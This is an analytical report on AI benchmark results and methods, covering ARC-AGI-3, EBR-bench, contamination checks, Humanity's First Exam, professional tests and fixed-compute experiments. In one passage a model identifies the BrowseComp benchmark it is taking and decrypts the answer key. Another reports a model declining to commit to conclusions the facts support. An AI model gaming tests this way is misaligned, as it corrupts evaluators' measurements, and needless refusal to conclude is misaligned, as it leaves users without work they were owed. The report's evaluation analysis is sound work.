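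The scoring rule compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people needed:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / AI actions)²

A model earns 25% for a level if it takes twice as many actions as the human baseline, and 4% if it takes five times as many, at which point testers stop it. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A player must finish each level to reach the next.

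Under these rules, a steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden jump in score. Suppose a model plays as efficiently as people do and has the same independent chance of finishing each level it reaches. Its expected score in a five-level game is about 2% if that chance is 20%, 12% if it is 50%, and 69% if it is 90%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for the first few months. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the next generation of models, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. It also describes several common failures, including one in which a model learned what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

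At the end of July, OpenAI blamed the test setup for some of this. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

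GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because the second run used an adapter that let the model keep its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with reasoning effort set to none. With the standard scaffold, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Keeping earlier work thus made more difference than thinking longer about each move.

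Other developers' models have since come close. The December results that Faisal reports are:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scaffold cannot explain the whole rise. The launch tests used about as little scaffolding as today's standard setup, and the best score in such a setup went from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than nine months. The adapters also contain no advice about ARC games, since developers offer the same features to any customer.

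A scaffold that people design for particular games can raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. The ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build scaffolds around three public games and then test them on the other public games. One such scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a custom agent at 100% on the public games, but this is weak evidence of general ability because the agent's makers could study those games in advance.

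The foundation considers GPT-6 Astra meaningful progress towards generalization, though not proof of human-level general intelligence. It had expected that AI able to finish the games would still need more exploration than people, but Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The foundation found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This is consistent with a threshold at which a moderate gain in understanding turns failure into near-perfect play.

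The claim that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it, so 99.9% is well above what an average person would score. Astra used experience more efficiently than people did, but it cost far more. The adapter run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

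The main uncertainty is still whether developers trained their models for the test. The foundation tries to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, and six months is long enough to generate many practice games. Narrow practice is less likely to explain a score near 100% because the private games have different mechanics. It could still do so, because every game shares the same grid, the same few controls and the need to discover a hidden goal.

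Other results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that its improvement was neither very narrow nor fully general. It only matched its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index, and it had the lowest of four reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, at 57.2%, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. A sharp rise in general ability should have raised both scores. Getting better at keeping track of a long interaction would help in ARC-AGI-3 and should help in other unfamiliar games, but it would not help much on exam questions.

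### Learning from practice in EBR-bench

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. The test covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and the player can complete up to 21 objectives. Models receive the rules, a card database and a map, and can keep notes between playthroughs. They are told that only the last playthroughs count, so they can experiment in the earlier ones.

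The first models tested, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, learned almost nothing over 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives an expert player completes. Newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Much of the models' trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds in a day, while a random player loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than 8 rounds. The models also tried few different decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest.

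Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice. This raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was not the whole problem. A more explicit guide later had a larger effect. Epoch took the results as evidence that models remained "fairly limited by their training distributions". It thought focused training would probably raise the scores and that developers had not made it a priority.

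Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure that the organisation adopted later in July:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs when the model gets only two

A model that completes 11 objectives after eight practice rounds and 9 without practice has a learning score of 2. Subtracting the result without practice separates learning from skill the model already had. Both results are the better of two playthroughs, so neither has an advantage from luck. Human players cannot forget the game and start again, so Epoch compares their last two playthroughs with their first two. This may exaggerate human learning, since people knew that their early games did not count.

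Learning scores on this test were at or below zero at first, and "stagnant" was a fair description of them in July. That description was out of date by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one version of the test and other frontier models gained 2 to 3. Epoch collected results from 13 people, the best of whom completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have sometimes matched the best person.

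Astra's first results were even higher. According to Epoch AI's page on *Benjamin Ou*, one of the researchers behind the benchmark, the model got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card. Epoch banned the card because it let players avoid the fatigue and travel problems the test was meant to pose. The ban is debatable, since the best human player had used the same card and finding a winning strategy is arguably what learning from experience should look like. Epoch's current figure for Astra comes from games without the card. Several other models scored about the same with and without it.

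The size of the learning gains is less certain than their direction. Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that reviewed the benchmark for Epoch in July, concluded that the setup might measure continual learning but held models back. One reason is compaction, in which the software summarises earlier play when the model's working memory fills up. Changing when this happens improved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost 3 objectives, which is as much as most frontier models now gain from practice.

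EBR-bench is still good evidence of a gain that carried over. Astra came out about two months after Epoch published the benchmark, which left little time to train for an obscure card game. OpenAI may well have trained Astra on long games or on keeping useful notes, but if so, that training helped with a game it probably didn't target. Epoch also recently found that frontier models went from barely winning Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting within months. That result is weaker evidence because the game is very popular, and the models' training data could include plenty of writing about it.

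### Checks for inflated scores

New tests are expensive, so most checks on benchmark scores compare different questions within an existing benchmark. Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, scored from −100 to 100. On average, 86 models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991.

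The average difference is more useful than the correlation. If every model had gained ten points by memorising public answers, the correlation could still be nearly perfect, but the average difference would be ten. A difference of −0.2 therefore makes widespread memorisation of the public questions very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about any single developer, because a ten-point gain by one model would move the average across 86 models by only about 0.1. Finding such a gain would require checking the individual results.

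Comparing scores on public and private questions of the same type cannot detect training on that type. If a developer trains a model on a million questions in the same style and on the same subjects, its scores on both sets will rise together. The model will be better at such questions, but its scores may be a poor guide to how well it does anything else. The ARC Prize Foundation criticized ARC-AGI-2 for this reason, and made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different in kind from the public ones to address it.

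Newly written questions rule out the possibility that the model saw the answers during training. But a model may score lower on them only because they are harder, which may explain GPT-6 Astra's lower score when OpenAI tested it on recent software flaws. One way to check is to give the old and new questions to people, or to models whose training ended before either set existed. If they score equally well on both sets, a newer model's lower score on the new questions suggests contamination.

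Models with web access can also find answers during the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, then located the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Removing test questions from the training data would not have prevented this. Testers have to block the relevant websites and read the records of what the model did, or use questions whose answers are nowhere online. A high score can also come from a real ability other than the one under test, in this case skill at recognising a benchmark and decrypting its answers rather than at finding obscure facts.

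Faulty questions, like those Stanford HAI's AI Index counted, can also expose memorisation. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly should score about 90%. A score of 97% would suggest that the model had learned some of the wrong answers, or that it shares the mistakes of the people who wrote them. The test works only if reviewers know which answers are wrong. It does not work for ambiguous questions, because a capable model may choose the official answer for good reasons.

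Selective reporting can also inflate scores. After OpenAI changed several figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the scaffold and the run. A developer that publishes its best run gains those points without any contamination, and testing on private questions would not reveal this. Small differences between developers' headline scores are therefore weak evidence of progress, but variation of a few points cannot explain the rise from below 1% to above 80% on ARC-AGI-3.

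### When a score can stand for an ability

Even if all of these checks came out well, it could still be unclear what a score measures. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies the idea to AI in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A person who wants help with taxes cares whether a model can do the mathematics, not how it scores on a set of mathematics problems. The score is useful to that person if doing well on the problems and on the taxes depends on the same ability.

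A system can do well on ARC puzzles without being able to do other tasks. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on the public test puzzles, more than many large language models, but it has no use outside such puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, with help from hand-written pattern detectors.

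ARC still has some value despite both results, but a high score is weaker evidence of general ability if the system was built for the puzzles. A general-purpose model that solves them without preparation has probably used an ability it can apply elsewhere, whereas a system built for them may have no such ability. Similarly, a high score on a human intelligence test means less if the person has practised the questions for weeks.

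Kearns suggests that combining many benchmarks can reduce the problem, because errors in separate measurements should partly cancel out. This works for errors that are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, such as chance variation between runs. But contamination, selective reporting and training on question types mostly push scores upwards, so averaging many benchmarks affected by them still gives an inflated result.

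Construct validity has stronger support when a score predicts results on different tasks that should need the same ability. ARC-AGI-3 has some of this support, because the model that first mastered its games also set a record on EBR-bench. However, success on ARC-AGI-3 did not predict a higher general index or better exam results. On present evidence, a high ARC-AGI-3 score may reflect skill at working out unfamiliar games and keeping track of them, which is broader than skill at ARC games but narrower than general intelligence.

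The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. The most informative scores may come from models that developers finished training before the test became public, and so could not have prepared for it. These would also be models the designers did not have when they chose the tasks, since the designers could otherwise have picked tasks because those models failed them.

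## Elementary and professional tasks across domains

ARC puzzles and unfamiliar games test whether a model can handle something new. Most of the work people give to AI is more ordinary, such as counting items in a photograph, reading a chart or answering a tax question. For this work, being right every time and in every field matters more. Humanity's First Exam covers the easy tasks, and several benchmarks based on business, tax and legal work cover the professional ones.

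### How Humanity's First Exam works

Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts in which users showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. They sorted the mistakes into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, following formatting rules and keeping track of positions, and wrote new questions, which they call seeds, for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and absurd for a frontier model to get wrong. At least one of five models then available had to fail it at least once in four tries.

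The researchers then wrote variants of each seed that changed surface details but kept the skill tested and the difficulty the same. In one seed, the model sees a sentence in coloured letters and must name the colour of the second letter of every word. Its variants instead use the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. The researchers also required that at least one model get each variant wrong.

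Four people answered each of 315 seed questions using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. Kelly and colleagues kept a family (a seed and its variants) only if at least three of the four got the seed right, which removed 64 families. An audit for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys removed another 115, nearly half of those remaining. The final test has 136 families, each with a seed and three variants. About 58% of the questions include a picture.

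Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in total. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strictest score, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% on a single try and 18.6% on the strictest score.

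### Uneven performance between pictures and text

The sixteen-try scores differ a lot by type of task, and some models are much more uneven than others:

| Model | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Spatial tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
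| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 83.7% | 62.4% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen almost matches Astra on symbols but is 42 points behind it on vision. Current models therefore do not uniformly lack domain robustness. Small differences in the reasoning column mean little because it covers only 18 families, and Astra's 88.9% is equivalent to failing two of them.

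People and models found different tasks hard. On the full set of candidate seeds, people's accuracy ranged from 76% on maths and symbols to 84% on vision, while the models averaged 98% on maths and symbols and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Part of the difference comes from the rules, since people without a calculator or copy-and-paste make clerical errors that software does not.

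Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the wrong answers. It attributed 73% to misreading a picture, and a second model attributed 72%. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Most of the questions include a picture, which explains part of the 73%, but the figure still implies that models made at least about twice as many errors per question with pictures as without. It mainly describes weaker models, since the top five produced only 9% of the wrong answers.

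Extra reasoning raised scores far more on text than on pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its sixteen-try score on maths and symbols rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across all 18 models, more effort added an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict formatting or wording rules and 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen did worse on vision at its highest setting (47.9%) than at its lowest (62.1%), though each figure has a margin of error of more than ten points.

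A plausible reason is that a model can check a spelling or a sum by writing out the steps, but it can't correct a miscount in a picture unless it looks at the image again more accurately. If so, letting models think longer would improve text tasks first, and vision would lag until developers improved how models process images. More thinking does not always help with text either. Gemini 4 Neon used about 9,900 reasoning tokens per answer at its highest setting and about 800 at its lowest, but its overall scores were practically equal.

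### Missing ability or unsteady use

GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single tries right, and its 92.4% on all sixteen is far above the roughly 70% that independent errors would give, mainly because it keeps missing the same questions. It solves 97.9% of the questions at least once in four tries and 97.5% on all four, so its results rarely vary between tries. It fails about a dozen of the 544 questions nearly every time.

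Those dozen are mostly spread across many families, whereas they would fall into a few if Astra lacked a whole skill, such as counting. If failures on the four questions of a family were unrelated, the chance of passing all four would be 0.975^4, or about 90.4%, and the measured figure is only two points higher. For the twelve best models, this difference is between 1.9 and 7.8 points, so failing one question only weakly predicts failing its variants. In most of the families where these models failed any question, they failed only one and solved the other three on every try.

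Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because in nearly every family a model solves at least one question at least once. That standard is generous, since a model that always solved one of the four questions and never solved the other three would meet it. The evidence suggests that Astra has the general skill but consistently fails particular questions, so another try would rarely help.

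The weaker models are better described as inconsistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solves 83.6% of the questions at least once in four tries but only 52.6% on all four. A user could improve its results by running it several times and taking the most common answer. The smallest models also made most of the errors in simple text procedures, and in about a third of these errors the model worked out the right result but then wrote a different one.

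Different companies' models often fail the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total. Such a variant may be harder than intended. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, played a role in 16% of the cases in which a model failed a question. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise.

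A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, since every model's correct answer would be marked wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures and flagged about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct, which is 0.3% of all answers. If faulty keys caused all of these, they would explain roughly 0.3 of Astra's 2.2 percentage points of error. The effect is small, but it will matter more as the best models approach a perfect score.

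### Question selection and the missing human floor

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The same models would probably make fewer mistakes on a random sample of equally simple requests. The selection also puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage against later ones. This effect may be modest, since GPT-5.5, which was used for filtering, scored 51.7% on all sixteen tries and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not, scored 54.2%.

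The comparison with people is even weaker. Individual people got 90.8% of the final seeds right, but the filter guaranteed them at least 75%, and they got only 80.3% of all 315 candidates right. Nobody answered the same seed twice or tried its variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%. If a person's errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would give only a 68% chance of getting four related questions right once each. Many human errors were slips of attention, like leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, and such slips probably vary from one try to the next.

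The study therefore does not establish that people are steadier than the best models on these tasks, but it does support the narrower claim that models fail some questions people find easy. Of the 86 final seeds that all four people solved, 60 had at least one failed attempt by a model. Models were also no better on these seeds (89% on a single try) than on seeds that one of the four people missed (93%), so users cannot rely on a question's simplicity to predict whether a model will get it right.

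### Gains between releases

Kelly and colleagues also tested some older models, which makes it possible to check whether steadiness is stagnant:

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 91.5% | 81.9% | 54.2% | 1,653 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 382 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 204 |
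| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% | 4,665 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 2,951 |

The sixteen-try score rose by 24 points between Anthropic's successive releases Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. About two points of this came from fewer refusals and other missing answers. Performance on this test also became more even, because the weakest areas improved most. Vision rose from 30.5% to 62.4% and spatial tasks from 33.4% to 74.3%, while reasoning and language barely moved from 81.5%.

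A rise in accuracy automatically raises the sixteen-try score, so the Claude figures do not show that steadiness improved separately. The change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence of a separate improvement. The share of questions the model solved at least once in four tries stayed at about 98%, but the share it solved on all four rose from 94.9% to 97.5%. Almost all of the gain came from questions that the older model solved sometimes and the newer one solves nearly every time. The margins of error for 94.9% and 97.5% overlap, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

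GPT-6.2 Astra made far fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and used about an eighth as many reasoning tokens per answer. On these simple tasks, accuracy, consistency and token efficiency all improved within a few releases.

Not every model line improved. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna scored 25.6%, compared with 28.6% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Luna, a difference well within the margin of error. It is also unclear whether the gains in other model lines came from improvement in a general ability. Developers could not have trained on the private questions, but embarrassing failures of this kind had circulated on social media for years, which gave developers a reason to work on counting and spatial tasks in particular.

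### Business cases

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions with no single right answer, taken from 238 business school cases in eighteen disciplines. Typical tasks include advising a hospital on a difficult promotion and valuing a carmaker that is going public. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and a language model judged whether an answer covered each point.

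Four OpenAI models spanning about two years answered the same questions. The average share of checklist points covered rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The share of complete answers, which cover every point, rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. This stricter measure gained more percentage points, though it also had more room to rise.

Complete answers are more common than the average coverage would suggest. The checklists contain 8,369 points, or nearly 14 per question. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 87.2% chance of covering each point, it would complete only about 15% of fourteen-point checklists. Part of the difference is due to shorter checklists, but omissions probably also cluster on certain questions, as errors do in Humanity's First Exam.

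Scores improved broadly, rising by more than ten points in all twelve disciplines with at least fifteen questions. The largest gains were in economics (31.7 points), accounting (28.8) and finance (28.7), where GPT-4 Turbo had been weak. Scores rose by 29 points on numerical questions and 20.8 on the others. If developers had improved only the quantitative skills that popular benchmarks measure, the gain on non-numerical questions should have been much smaller.

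Average coverage across GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash still varies by field, from 80.1% in marketing and sales to 95.0% in business and government relations. The disciplines rank in nearly the same order for all three models, so the differences probably come more from the questions than from any one developer's training. However, discipline explains little about the score on any single question, because nearly half of the variation in scores is between questions about the same case.

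Finance scores may overstate models' ability. Models scored 85.9% on questions about real companies and 70.9% on questions about fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that models have memorized the real companies' accounts from public filings and the press. Such memorization would be a mild form of contamination that raises scores even when no test question has leaked, and it would not help a user whose company is not in the news.

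GPT-5.4 improved only slightly on GPT-5, gaining 2.3 points in coverage and 1.1 points in complete answers. Patel and colleagues say that slower progress is expected near the ceiling. This is reasonable for coverage but less so for complete answers, because more than half of the answers are still incomplete. Some checklists may contain more items than any sensible answer would include. The judge also ignores false statements about anything that is not on the checklist, so a model can raise its score by writing more, even if some of it is wrong.

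Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic marketed mainly for software engineering, covered 88.0% of the points and completed 50.9% of the answers. The older and much smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 88.4% and completed 49.6%. Patel and colleagues tentatively conclude that training for software work does not necessarily help with business analysis. This supports Epoch AI's "contingent" world, but the evidence is limited because scores are near the checklist's practical ceiling, so a real improvement might not show up.

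### Reading clocks

Clock reading became a standard example of uneven ability because it is easy for people. The ClockBench benchmark has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. In its first results, reported by The Decoder, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% by March 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

This progress was rapid but uneven across developers. The next three models, from the Qwen and Gemini families, read between 28.9% and 39.4% of the clocks correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6, which led a popular ranking of chatbots by user votes in the same month, read 8.9% correctly. People who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes, while models were off by one to three hours, which suggests that the models confused the hands or misjudged their direction.

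Targeted training has helped only partly. In an experiment described by Stanford HAI, models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images improved on familiar designs but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands, as one would expect if models learn visual skills one at a time. The 50.6% figure predates the large gains in vision on Humanity's First Exam, so current models may well read clocks better.

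### Tax, finance and law

The AI Index also reports professional tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models on tasks such as tax questions and loan agreements. Later results come from Vals AI's *TaxEval* (2026), Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), Vals AI's *MortgageTax* (2026) and Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026):

| Test | Content | Best score in the AI Index | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxEval | Tax questions | 77.1% | 80.4% (September 2026) |
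| CorpFin | Long credit agreements | 68.3% | 73.2% (August 2026) |
| MortgageTax | Images of tax certificates | 69.4% | 72.1% (September 2026) |
| LegalBench | Legal reasoning | 87.4% | 88.6% (October 2026) |

TaxEval scores have improved the least. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model on most tests, scored 74.8%. On CorpFin, however, GPT-4o scored 45.9%, and the best score is now 27 points higher. Both tests come from the same company and use the same kind of grading, so it is unlikely that models' professional knowledge as a whole stagnated.

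Vals AI has stopped running new models on the first three tests because it considers them saturated, even though the best scores are between 72% and 80%. Some of the remaining questions may have answers that experts would dispute. One CorpFin question, for example, is whether a contract contains any unusual terms, which is a matter of judgment. Such questions could keep scores from rising above 80% even if the models improved.

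The company's newer and harder tests separate models much better. They require a model to carry out research or prepare a piece of work over many steps. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports results up to late November 2026, including a striking comparison between two releases from the Chinese developer Moonshot:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 53.0% | 62.5% |
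| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (software tasks) | 17.2% | 63.6% |
| Legal Research Bench | 46.2% | 37.5% |
| Tax Agent Bench | 33.4% | 24.9% |

The overall index rose by almost ten points, while the scores for tax and legal research each fell by more than eight. A reader who saw only the index would conclude that the newer model was better at everything, including legal work. If a single general ability had driven the large gain in software, the tax and legal research scores should have risen at least a little.

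Claude Fable 5.2 similarly came first on the Vals Index when it was released, but scored 32.1% on Tax Agent Bench, against 50.8% for Fable 5.1. It scored 24 points higher than Fable 5.1 on Humanity's First Exam, so whether the newer model is more reliable depends on the task. The test settings may explain some of the lower tax score, because Vals AI ran Fable 5.2 at high reasoning effort, one step below the maximum setting that Kelly and colleagues used.

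Models can score low in law and tax because they hold back conclusions, even when they have the relevant knowledge. Vals AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which got 15.2% on Tax Agent Bench, often declined to commit to a conclusion that the facts supported. The checklist required the conclusion, so the model failed. Training a model to be more cautious could therefore lower its professional scores without making it less able to do the work.

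A model can be strong in several fields at once. Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on Vals AI's finance and legal indexes and second on its overall index, and it scored 93.7% on building web applications. But even Neon scored only 54.9% on Tax Agent Bench and 56.3% on legal research, so at the end of 2026 the best broad models were still far from dependable at long professional tasks.

Complete answers are also rare in law. On Vals AI's test of questions about US immigration, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 75.4% but gave a fully correct answer to only 26.3% of the questions. The main gap was in rules from 2025 and 2026, where models covered 7.3% of the checklist points, compared with 64.0% for established law. Web search helped, but the best model with search still covered only 43.1% of the points on recent rules. More general ability would not fix this by itself, because a model cannot deduce a new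 regulation. A model with a high average score would still serve someone poorly if their case depended on a recent rule.

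## Experiments that hold the computing budget fixed

On the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's newer models made fewer errors while using fewer reasoning tokens. On harder tasks, models often do better when they can write more, so a new model's higher score may come from greater ability or just from a larger computing budget. One way to tell is to give every model the same very large budget and record how much of it each one uses.

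*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The researchers tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also reused the institute's earlier results on cybersecurity tasks for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

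| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Computer work through typed commands | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics (public problems) | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench | Difficult medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
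| Cyber tasks | Breaking into systems to retrieve a hidden string | 71 | 50 million |

Most of these limits are far above the usual ones, which are about 64,000 tokens for a question from Humanity's Last Exam and 1 million for a FrontierMath problem. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier work with a summary so the run could continue.

Each of the six models had ten runs on every task in the first five benchmarks. In five of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the other five, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 times in either case, but the run stopped early if the model kept submitting equivalent answers. The cyber tasks had five runs each, all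 with feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. This rule is generous to runs without feedback, because a model could find the right answer, replace it with a wrong one and still get credit. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench. The results therefore show how often a model can find a correct answer when someone else can recognise it, which is more often than the model would deliver one on its own.

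### What a larger budget adds

Raising the budget from its usual level to the experiment's limit added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. It added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budgets are already large, and hardly changed the HealthBench scores. On the cyber tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

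A small fixed budget can hide progress. On FrontierMath, as models used more tokens, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving fairly early, whereas later models generally kept solving more problems. A test that stopped every model at the usual limit would have understated the newer models' lead.

Some of the gain from a large budget comes from having many chances to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing, but a model that is told its last answer was wrong can still work through a list of plausible ones. Such feedback is realistic in programming, where tests can reveal a mistake, but less so for academic questions that nobody has answered yet.

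McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether a budget is better spent on one long run or ten short ones by comparing pass@1 with pass@10 at the same total number of tokens. Ten short runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks, and the three newest scored slightly lower on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. They seem to make better use of a long run. Their results may also vary less between runs, which would make repeated attempts less useful.

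### Reach, token efficiency and solve rate

To find out what had improved between releases, McFadyen and colleagues separated progress into reach, token efficiency and solve rate. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. For those tasks only, they calculated the solve rate and the number of output tokens in successful runs.

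They then fitted a regression for each part. The one for token use is:

log₁₀(tokens) = α + β₁g + β₂d + β₃gd + task effect

The variable g measures release date and rises by one from the oldest model to the newest. The variable d is the task's typical solve rate across models, so a higher value means an easier task. The task effect accounts for some tasks needing more tokens than others, whichever model attempts them. For a task of average difficulty, β₁ gives the change from the oldest model to the newest.

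Because the logarithm has base 10, the TerminalBench coefficient of −0.174 means that the newest model used 10^−0.174, or 0.67, times as many tokens as the oldest, a saving of 33%. The coefficient for the cyber tasks is −0.599, a saving of 75%. The other two regressions use ordinary percentage points. The table shows all the changes over about ten months, or a year for the cyber tasks:

| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per success | Solve rate on reachable tasks |
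|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | +48.8 points | −75% | +21.8 points |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 points | −33% | +14.6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | −19% | +10.2 points |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 points | −32% (not significant) | +60.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 points | +7% (not significant) | +22.3 points |
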